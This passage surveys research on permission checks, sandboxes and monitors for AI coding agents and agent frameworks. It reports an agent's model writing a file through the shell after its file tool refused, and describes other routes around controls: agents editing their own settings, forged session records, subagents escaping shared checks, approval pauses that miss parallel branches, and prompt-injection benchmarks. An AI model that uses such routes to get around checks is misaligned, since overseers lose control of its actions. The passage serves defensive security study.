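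OpenAI has since added permission profiles, which *Permissions* describes as named policies that combine rules on files and network destinations. For its own staff, OpenAI allows only the two confined sandbox modes. It also sends eligible approval requests to a reviewing agent and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain.

### Judging a shell command by its text

A command that stays within a sandbox's limits can still delete a week of unsaved work or send unfinished code to an approved server. Agents therefore also examine the text of a command before running it.

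Claude Code's shell rules match the text of a command against patterns in which an asterisk stands for anything. Claude Code also splits a chain of commands into its parts, requires permission for each, and applies deny rules to commands nested inside loops. It strips certain wrappers, such as a program that only limits how long another may run. In Manual mode, it asks the user if it can't parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

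Rules on shell commands remain hard to enforce because a shell is a programming language. It has variables, loops and ways to build one command from the output of another, so the text that names a program or file may not exist until the command runs. Reflective calls defeated Java rewriters for the same reason. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to restrict a download tool to one website. The rule misses the same request if the options come in a different order or the address is in a variable. It also doesn't detect when an address redirects to another site.

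The other difficulty is that one permitted program can run others. Many developer tools, including package runners, build tools and interpreters for languages such as Python, exist to do this. A rule that permits such a tool with any arguments permits everything the tool can run. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each command run through the tool, which is tedious but precise. Even then, a rule that permits a project's tests also permits whatever the test files contain, and the agent can usually edit those files.

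For these reasons Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule on a program "isn't a security boundary around the program". A miss isn't always harmful, because the remaining rules and the permission mode still apply to the command. In Manual mode the user usually gets a prompt, but in bypass mode the command runs.

#### CARE: how much text alone can catch

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, cite a flaw that shows the risk of deciding by text. Claude Code versions before 1.0.93 could mistake some disguised commands for read-only ones. The researchers built a checker that looks at each shell command in three stages before it runs:

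1. *Canonicalization* puts the command into a standard form. It removes wrappers and undoes some quoting and encoding, without running anything.
2. *Attribution* gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. They rate the kind of operation, the files it touches, its match with 139 known dangerous patterns, and its structure.
3. *Resolution* settles the unclear cases, sometimes by asking a language model.

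The second stage combines the scores into one number, which leads to one of three outcomes:

```
score = 0.3 × operation + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

score below 0.15             allow
score from 0.15 up to 0.35   warn
score of 0.35 or more        deny
```

The path score depends on whether a command reads or writes a file. Printing a system file scores low and adding a line to it scores high, but any access to a file that holds secrets scores high. If the parser fails on a command that contains high-risk terms, the checker denies the command.

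In one example, a command sets another program to run when the shell exits, a trick for keeping access to a machine. The operation scores 0.60 and the other three score 0, so the total is 0.18 and the outcome is a warning. None of the evidence is strong enough to deny the command outright, so the checker sends the command to the language model, which classifies it as dangerous and blocks it.

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. Most of the dangerous ones came from a public library of attack simulations, and most of the safe ones from a collection of everyday commands. They tuned the checker on 1,313 other commands and kept close variants of the same command out of the test. CARE caught 167 of the dangerous commands (75.91 percent) and wrongly blocked 3 of the safe ones (0.91 percent), taking an average of 2.32 milliseconds per command. A version without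 the language model caught the same number, wrongly blocked six and took 0.34 milliseconds.

CARE's result compares well with the alternatives. A language model that judged every command caught 67 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly blocked 11 percent of the safe ones. IBM's Granite Guardian, a general content safety model, caught 82 percent but blocked nearly half of the safe commands. CARE also had little effect on ordinary work. An agent solved 57.00 percent of 300 everyday shell tasks with it and 57.33 percent with no checker.

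But CARE let through 53 of the 220 dangerous commands, and catching more of them means more false alarms. When the researchers lowered the warning threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 in the version without a language model, detection rose to 97 percent and false alarms to 23 percent. False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms when dangerous commands are rare. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 of them, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

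CARE performed worse on commands from other sources. Its false alarm rate rose to between 8 and 13 percent on three outside test sets, partly because some of their safe commands were designed to look dangerous. On a set of published exploits, a simple keyword filter did better overall than CARE.

The most realistic test used 600 commands that a language model wrote when given harmful instructions. With no checker, 75 percent of them ran successfully in a container. The version of CARE without a language model cut this to 37 percent, but the full version only to 53 percent. The full version's judging model reduced false alarms on ordinary commands, but in this test it approved some commands that the fixed rules had flagged, perhaps because the same model had written them.

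CARE also checks each command separately, so it may allow a download and, several steps later, a command that runs the downloaded file, if neither looks dangerous by itself. Liu and colleagues present it as a partial defence and conclude that users still need a sandbox.

### Thirteen experiments on three agents

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked where agents enforce their limits. Ring 0 is the most privileged level of a processor, where an operating system's kernel runs. They looked in coding agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating systems textbooks, such as process isolation and file permissions, and found none for 65. For 25 mechanisms that were unclear from the documentation, they ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI (the command-line version of Codex) and Google's Gemini CLI.

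Each run took place in a fresh container with no internet access. All three agents used the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so differences in behaviour came from the agents' software and instructions. The researchers tested three permission modes: default, one that approves file edits, and bypass. In some runs, a script replaced the model and made fixed tool calls, to show what the software would block regardless of the model. In others, with five runs for each combination, the model chose its own actions, to show what happens in practice. The researchers judged the results from the state of the container, because a tool's report could be wrong.

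For 16 of the 25 mechanisms the result matched what the researchers had expected from the documentation. Seven needed a more precise description, and two turned out to exist in a weak form where the researchers had expected nothing. These are the findings closest to the problem of bypassed checks:

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Write a file outside the project in bypass mode | A shell command succeeded in all three agents. Gemini CLI's file tool refused, but its model got the file written through the shell in 5 of 5 runs |
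| Contact an internal server | A scripted shell command reached it in all three. With a real model, Codex CLI reached it in 5 of 5 runs, Gemini CLI in 1 and Claude Code in none |
| Write to the agent's own settings file | All three could in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI also could in the mode that approves edits |
| Resume a session after someone adds a forged entry to its saved record | All three treated the entry as a message from the user, in 24 of 24 runs |
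| Overwrite a file that has changed since the agent read it | Only Claude Code's built-in write tool refused. With a real model, the other change survived in all 99 valid runs |

The first row shows how an agent can get around tool rules by using the shell. In four of the five Gemini CLI runs, the file tool had already refused the write when the model turned to the shell. Nobody had instructed the model to evade anything. The file tool's check worked as designed but did not change the outcome.

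Bypass mode explains part of this, since users choose it to avoid checks. In the default mode and the mode that approves edits, Codex's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt still worked. The result is more worrying for Gemini CLI, because a user who sees its file tool refuse a path even in bypass mode could reasonably conclude that the path is protected.

In the second row, Claude Code scored zero because its model never tried to reach the internal server. The scripted run had already shown that the shell could reach it, so the score does not show that the software would have blocked an attempt. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have built-in web-fetching tools that check the address, but Codex CLI has none, so its model used the shell. The two scores come from the same model, and the researchers think the difference comes from the tools and instructions that each agent supplies. Similarly,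 in the last row, the software mostly lacked a check, and the model protected the other change by rereading the file or adding to its end.

Five runs can't establish much about rare events. Li and colleagues calculate that five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent. They also tested only one model and particular versions of software that changes often. They ran the agents without their interactive screens. The scripted results are more reliable because they don't depend on a model's choices.

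Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, found in Codex that command approval missed some actions that the file-system boundary still limited.

#### The reviewing model as a monitor

Claude Code and Codex can both hand approval decisions to a second model. Li and colleagues tested what happens when that model fails by sending each agent five kinds of bad response, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection. Both agents blocked the action every time, though only after one to three minutes of retries. When the researchers had the agents request harmless actions, Codex's reviewer approved all 30, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. Each review used about 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for) in Codex and between 30,000 and 180,000 in Claude Code.

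A reviewing model can consider a command's purpose, which a pattern can't, but it relies on text that it's supposed to judge. Both reviewers receive the proposed action in the agent's own words. Codex's reviewer also receives the agent's justification and the output of earlier tools, and Codex stores the decision in a file that the agent can write to. Anderson required that a program be unable to tamper with its monitor, but here the agent supplies part of the monitor's input. Li and colleagues identified this exposure but didn't measure how often it would matter, because they didn't try to trick either reviewer into approving something harmful.

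The same concern applies to settings files, which control what the agent may do, and saved sessions, which determine what it believes the user has asked for. The researchers showed that agents could write to their own settings, but not that the software would then adopt the change.

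## Agent frameworks: generated code, subagents and counting the paths

Claude Code and Codex come with built-in controls. Many developers instead build their own agents with a framework, a library that runs the loop between a language model and its tools. The developer writes an ordinary function, such as one that sends an email, then registers it as a tool and wraps it in a check that runs before every call the model makes to it. The agent may still have other ways to send an email.

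### Three ways past a wrapped tool

#### Code that the model writes

Many frameworks include a tool that runs shell commands or scripts. If the model writes a script that connects to a mail server, the wrapper on the email tool never runs. Shell commands can bypass coding agents' file rules in the same way, and framework makers are fairly open about this.

LangChain, a company that makes several agent frameworks, lets developers attach path rules to agents built with its Deep Agents library. The rules cover seven built-in tools for listing, finding, reading, writing, editing and deleting files. They don't cover tools the developer adds, tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for outside programs to offer tools to agents, or sandboxes where the agent can run commands. In one such sandbox setup, LangChain's software raises an error if a developer writes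 a path rule that a shell command could get around. That is safer than accepting a rule and never applying it, as Claude Code does with folder rules for its search tool.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, another library for building agents, has "tool guardrails", which can block a call or replace its result. They apply to functions that the developer registers but, according to OpenAI, not to the built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and patching files, or to the tools that OpenAI hosts. A developer could therefore guard many small functions and leave the most powerful tool unguarded. The commercial wrapper described in Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* has similar gaps, because it excludes shell and computer tools, hosted tools, MCP tools and agents used as tools.

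#### Subagents

In Deep Agents, a subagent inherits its parent's rules unless the developer gives it its own list, which replaces the parent's. LangChain notes that an empty list removes all restrictions. A short list can remove nearly as many, because the library allows any operation that no rule matches. For example, a developer who writes a single rule to protect one more folder from a subagent would unintentionally remove all the parent's rules for that subagent.

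In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a subagent can inherit too much permission from its parent. Anthropic warns that if the parent runs in bypass mode, auto mode or the mode that accepts file edits, all its subagents run in that mode too. Bypass mode also approves most calls before they reach the developer's own approval function. Anthropic's software prints a warning about this, with a recommendation to move the checks into a hook that runs before each tool call.

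In OpenAI's SDK, an agent can hand the conversation over to another agent. The model makes the handoff through a tool call, but OpenAI explains that tool guardrails don't run on it because the SDK processes handoffs separately. OpenAI also says that the function for turning an agent into a tool doesn't directly accept guardrail options. The developer has to put the guardrails on the second agent's own tools.

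These settings all control what a subagent may do, but none gives the subagent's checks a record of what the parent has already done.

#### Libraries that contact a service directly

A registered tool is ordinary code, and it may use packages that make their own network connections. For example, a tool might draw a chart with a package that uploads the data to a web service. The wrapper approves the request to draw a chart, and the upload happens inside the approved call. Another part of the program might also import the email library and call it without the registered tool. An MCP server is even harder to cover, since its code runs in a separate process and sometimes on someone else's computer.

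Code from the agent can also bypass a safety library that runs in the same process by leaving the library out, replacing its functions or changing its answer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem in four open-source agents. It compares the agent's software to an operating system's kernel and its tools to system calls. In all four agents, the software that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the software that processed outside input, whereas an operating system would separate the two.

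### One flag for two agents

Subagents can defeat the file-then-send rule even when every tool has a correct check. Suppose a parent agent reads a private file and asks a subagent to email a summary. If each agent keeps its own record, the events run like this:

```
  parent agent                       subagent

  read private file
    privateRead = true
  start subagent with summary
                                     privateRead = false   (new record)
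                                     send email

privateRead is false, so allow
```

The subagent never opened the file, so its flag is accurate. The private text reached it in its instructions, which the monitor doesn't treat as a read. A Java program has the same problem if two class loaders each create their own copy of the monitor's class. With one shared record, the check catches the sequence:

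```
  parent agent             shared record            subagent

  read private file  --->  privateRead = true
  start subagent
                           privateRead = true  <--- send email

refuse
```

Copying the flag when the subagent starts would also work here, but it would fail if the parent read the file after starting the subagent and then passed on the text in a message, or if the subagent read the file and returned the contents to the parent. A shared record covers both cases, as long as every agent's reads and sends go through checks that use it.

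A shared record also blocks more harmless work. If ten subagents are researching a question and one reads a private file, the other nine can no longer send anything, though they never received its contents. Because the agents run at the same time, one agent's send can pass its check and then overlap with another agent's read, as can happen with threads in a Java program.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a framework that has much of what a shared record needs. It sends calls to local tools, MCP tools and subagents' tools through one permission function, records each decision in a trace, and notes which parent started which subagent. Its rules can depend on the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the software. A rule could test `privateRead` if parent and child shared that state. The paper claims no formal safety guarantee, and the design doesn't cover what an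 approved tool does internally.

### When a pause stops only part of a run

A pause for human approval has a similar problem if the framework pauses only one branch of an agent's work. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested approval pauses, cancellation and timeouts in six frameworks. To count as effective, these controls had to satisfy four properties:

1. While a run waits for approval, none of its controlled actions happens.
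2. A rejected action never happens.
3. When a run resumes, each action happens at most once.
4. Once the caller sees that a run has stopped, through cancellation or a timeout, none of its later actions takes effect.

Khan wrote a small workflow for each case, with no language model involved, and logged when each action happened. The table shows where the controls failed:

| Framework | Action happens during an approval pause | Action repeats on resuming | Action happens after cancellation | Action happens after a timeout |
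|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | No result | Yes | The caller waits past the deadline while the action finishes |

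LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan imposed a deadline from outside. OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow its timeout on a tool that it couldn't interrupt, which avoids the problem.

The approval failure occurs when a framework runs several branches at once. The pause stops the branch that contains the approval step, but an action on a neighbouring branch goes ahead, and a later rejection can't undo it. Khan ran 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out when this happens. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the pause ran before the decision. None of the 331 actions on parallel branches in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval step on its own branch.

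Developers can therefore prevent the failure by giving a risky action its own approval step. Khan calls the result a mismatch between what the controls do and what users expect, and leaves open whether it is a bug. The expectation is reasonable, since OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes human review as pausing the run, not a branch of it. LangChain's Deep Agents groups several calls that need approval into one pause and asks for a decision on each, which helps if the developer has marked every risky tool as needing approval.

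Khan also connected four language models to LangGraph, with the approval step on one branch and the consequential action on another. The action happened during the pause for approval in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which the model requested the action alongside other calls. The tasks tended to prompt such requests. On τ-bench, a public set of customer service tasks, the models mostly acted one step at a time, and none of 71 batches containing a controlled call also included a harmless lookup. Khan collected 13 public reports of related failures, but none described an action that happened while someone was deciding whether to approve it.

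#### A gate outside the framework

A framework could prevent the failure by making neighbouring branches wait, which would lose some of the speed of running them together. Khan's alternative, SoundGate, is a separate process that must approve each action before it happens. A wrapper around the tool submits the action with two labels, one for the run and one for the action itself. The gate then works through these rules in order:

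```
  the run has stopped                      refuse
  this run already released this action    refuse as a duplicate
  a person rejected this action            refuse
  the action needs approval                hold until a decision
  anything else                            release
```

Only the submitted action waits, so other branches can continue reading and computing. The gate blocked every failure in the table, and in the repeated runs with live models no action happened during a pause. With automatic approval on 20 τ-bench tasks, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and added about 1.1 milliseconds to each. The wrapper is 22 lines of Python.

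If a subagent submits its actions under its own run label, cancelling the parent's run won't block them. The gate also keeps monitor state, which can go wrong. In randomised testing, an early version released a held action when a program resubmitted it without the approval requirement, then released it again when the approval arrived. Khan fixed this and used several verification tools to check a model of the gate's logic.

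#### Calls that skip the gate

SoundGate can check only the actions that reach it. To find calls that don't, Khan wrote a static checker, which reads a program's source code without running it. The developer lists the functions that have outside effects, and the checker reports any direct call to them that bypasses the wrapper. It misses calls whose target is set only at run time, as Java rewriters missed reflective calls. It also doesn't look inside third-party packages, so it wouldn't find the upload in the chart example. Khan recommends it only for catching accidental mistakes.

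A kernel rule covers these cases without anyone having to find the calls. Khan placed the tool's process in a group to which Linux applies a small filter program. When a process in the group tries to open a connection or send a network message, the filter blocks it unless the destination is the gate's address. Another version gives the process a private network that contains only the gate. Khan ran the repaired workflows from all five Python frameworks in such a network, and they passed the same tests as before.

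With this rule, a forgotten wrapper causes an error that someone will notice instead of an unapproved email. Boxify made the same tradeoff for Android apps. The network rule doesn't cover files, local connections between processes or shared memory. Khan blocked those with a seccomp filter, and used Landlock where a tool needs to write to its own folder. Khan also suggests blocking io_uring on any kernel where its connections would bypass the network filter.

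However, the rule is hard to apply to Khan's design, in which the wrapper itself contacts the outside service after the gate approves the action. A process that can reach only the gate can't do this. A relay at the gate's address would have to contact the service on the tool's behalf, as Boxify's Broker does for apps. The relay would need the service's passwords or keys, and the user would have to trust one more program.

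### Counting the paths

A kernel rule can block a whole class of routes without anyone listing them. Some developers instead list each route and check it, as Son (2026) did in *Governed MCP* for Anima OS, an experimental operating system whose kernel checks an agent's tool calls. Agents run as WebAssembly, a portable bytecode, and can reach the rest of the system only through functions that the kernel provides. Most of the checks are quick tests of details such as the call's format and the agent's level of trust, and together they take about 11 microseconds. One check uses a language model to assess whether the call is dangerous, which takes about 358 milliseconds.

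To test whether any call could avoid this gateway, Son built a program that runs inside the system and goes through its lists of available functions, tools and system calls. For each entry, the program records whether a check applies and how the call reaches it. It also submits a trial call to each MCP tool, without executing it, to confirm that the gateway returns a verdict, and confirms that the gateway denies a dangerous trial call. The result was 59 paths, 43 of them with a check:

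| Kind of path | Total | Checked | No check needed | Check missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions for WebAssembly agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls for ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The ten paths that need no check either return only descriptive information or touch no protected resource. The six paths that lack checks store and fetch data, use a key-value store, or send and receive messages. Son plans to add those checks later.

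In the first version of the paper, Son claimed 123 paths, all of them mediated. Son withdrew that claim in the July 2026 revision and now claims complete mediation only for the functions and MCP tools in the first two rows. The recount disproved the earlier claim and produced a short list of repairs.

A count like this can't show that the list is complete. Son's program finds the paths that the system's developers registered, so it can't find a flaw in the compiler that isolates the agents, a signal hidden in the timing of calls, or data passed between agents through shared memory. The proofs about Java rewriters had the same limit, because they covered only the methods on the policy writer's list.

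The proportion of checked paths is also a poor measure of how safe the system is. About 73 percent of the paths have a check, but an agent that could reach the unchecked call for sending messages might need only that call to break the file-then-send rule. Paths also differ greatly in what they allow. A tool that runs shell commands counts as one path, although a single command can do as much as most of the other tools combined. The total depends on how the system is divided into paths, which may partly explain why it fell from 123 to 59.

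The count also doesn't measure whether the checks reach good decisions. On 101 test calls, the gateway caught 30 of 37 dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones. One of the missed calls would have hidden every file in a website's folder, but looked like ordinary renaming. The language model also judges each call separately. It would stop a private file from leaking if the read itself looked dangerous, but it keeps no equivalent of `privateRead`.

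### ClawLess: the file-then-send rule in system calls

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, place the check below the agent's tools and assume that the agent will eventually turn malicious. Their policies divide the system into three scopes: a sandbox for scripts the agent obtains, the agent itself, and the monitor. Each scope has permissions on files, processes and network sockets (a program's endpoints for network connections). One rule holds for every object e:

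```
P(e, Sandbox)  ⊆  P(e, Agent)  ⊆  P(e, Monitor)
```

Here P(e, Agent) is the set of permissions that the agent has on e. A script can therefore never do more than the agent that runs it. The same rule for subagents would forbid the Deep Agents setting in which an empty list removes the parent's restrictions. Before the agent starts, a solver checks that the configuration follows rules like this one.

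Lu and colleagues also give a version of the file-then-send rule. Let f be a sensitive file, s an outbound socket and t a moment in time, and read □ as "from then on":

```
Read ∈ P(f, Agent, t)   ⇒   □ ¬ ( Write ∈ P(s, Agent) )
```

Once the agent reads the file, it permanently loses permission to write to the socket. A policy without memory would have to forbid either the read or the write from the start. Because the rule covers the agent's scope rather than a particular process, it should also apply to a subagent in that scope. That would solve the two-agent example, but the rule is as coarse as `privateRead`.

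A compiler translates the permissions into system calls. Permission to read a file, for example, covers the ordinary read call, the call that maps a file into memory, and the call that copies a file straight to a socket, which also requires permission to write to the socket. At run time, small programs in the Linux kernel intercept each system call and look up the rule for it. Scripts run in an additional sandbox built on gVisor, which handles most system calls in an ordinary process so that fewer reach the real kernel.

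Lu and colleagues believe that a full translation is feasible because the system call interface is now very stable. One reason for doubt is that the kernel keeps gaining io_uring operations that don't arrive as separate system calls. Their monitor also intercepts calls as they enter the kernel, where Watson's wrappers had races over arguments in the program's memory. Their example for reading avoids such races by looking up the file from the number the kernel assigned when the file was opened, but a check on the file name in an open request would need more care.

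The solver's proof covers the policy but not the programs that enforce it. ClawLess's design has a clear rule for this problem, but Lu and colleagues report no measurements of speed or of attacks stopped, so there is little evidence so far of how well it works.

### Kairos: holding an action until its purpose is clear

A monitor below the tools observes every action but often can't determine whether it is legitimate. Suppose an agent is setting up a code project, and a guide on the web tells it to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, but this one might steal a password. Hempel, Loose and colleagues built a monitor that can postpone the decision (*KAIROS*, 2026).

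The agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. It can reach its working folder, the network and the user only through channels that the monitor controls. A tool call, a shell command and a script the model wrote all appear there as the same file operations and network requests. The agent needs no changes, and any subagents inside the machine share one history. For each new action e, the monitor considers the history σ and chooses one of three outcomes:

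```
δ(σ, e)  =  REFUSE     if one of the operator's rules forbids e
            RELEASE    if the policy can vouch for e
            DEFER      otherwise
```

The policy approves an action if the values that control it, such as an address or a command, come from a source the operator trusts, and any sensitive data it carries is cleared for the destination. Kairos keeps a list of values from trusted sources and compares them with the values in each action, ignoring capitalization and spaces.

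In the example, Kairos can't trace the script to a trusted source, so it defers the write and puts the script in a temporary copy of the folder while the agent continues working. When the agent saves a new version of the code, the script runs and tries to send out a private key, but the policy blocks it. A second language model, which Hempel and colleagues call the oracle, then reviews the history and discards the script before it reaches the real folder.

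Kairos can also hold a network request that changes something and give the agent a stand-in reply in the meantime. If the agent needs the real answer, for example when it fetches a web page, the oracle has to decide immediately. When Kairos refuses a held action, it can restore the files but not the agent's memory, so it tells the agent that the action never took place.

#### Test results and costs

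Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in content that the agent reads:

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Successful attacks, without and with Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% and 2.7% | 82.7% and 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, with open-ended tasks | GPT-4o | 37.8% and 1.7% | 53.3% and 51.7% |
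| AutoDojo, with attacks that adapt to the defence | GPT-4o mini | 52.4% and 8.8% | 66.7% and 65.3% |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan in advance, stopped nearly all attacks, but agents using it completed only 38.0 percent of ordinary tasks. On AutoDojo, Kairos let through 7.7 percent of attacks. Progent, which restricts tool calls, let through slightly fewer, but agents using it also completed slightly fewer tasks.

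To see what deferring decisions contributed, the researchers also ran a strict version that refuses everything the policy doesn't allow outright. It stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. Most of the security therefore comes from the policy, while deferring decisions lets the agent complete more ordinary tasks.

Kairos adds about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.15 to a network request. The oracle increases the number of tokens by 17.7 percent in ordinary use and 33.6 percent under attack. Long tasks are affected more, because later steps often depend on a held action. During attacks on AgentDyn, the agent completed 37.1 percent of its tasks with Kairos and 55.5 percent without a defence.

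#### Can a boundary monitor judge what it sees?

The main objection to this placement is that the monitor has to infer what an action means. A check on a refund tool receives the customer and the amount as separate, labelled values, while a boundary monitor receives a web request containing text. Aurasium had the same problem on Android, where it had to reconstruct a text message from a string of bytes.

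The monitor can't follow text through the model, so it also has to guess where a value came from. If the agent rewords a sensitive paragraph, Kairos no longer recognises it. The reworded text could then go to an approved address without a review, whereas the `privateRead` flag would have blocked the send. But Kairos can also release a harmless report that the flag would have stopped. Hempel and colleagues considered marking everything the agent writes with the labels of everything it has read, but this would defer almost every action after the first piece of untrusted text.

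They reply that tool checks and boundary checks complement each other. Tool checks have better information but cover only declared tools, while boundary checks cover every action with less information. If the policy can't express a rule at the boundary, the oracle can use the user's request and the history to judge the action. The oracle can make mistakes because it has to read the untrusted text it is judging. The adaptive attacks that still succeeded used tasks in which the user told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle mistook the document's instructions for the user's. But the oracle can release only actions that the policy deferred, and it can't override a refusal. If it fails to answer, Kairos refuses the action.

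The reply is convincing about coverage, but the benchmarks don't test how well Kairos copes with the missing information. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so there was no real boundary to monitor. Hempel and colleagues turned each simulated tool call into an event, and their policy specified which argument held the destination and whether the tool's effect was reversible. A deployed monitor wouldn't have those labels. The benchmarks also contain no attacks whose steps are each legitimate. The researchers conclude that testing this kind of defence will require a benchmark in which agents act on a real system.
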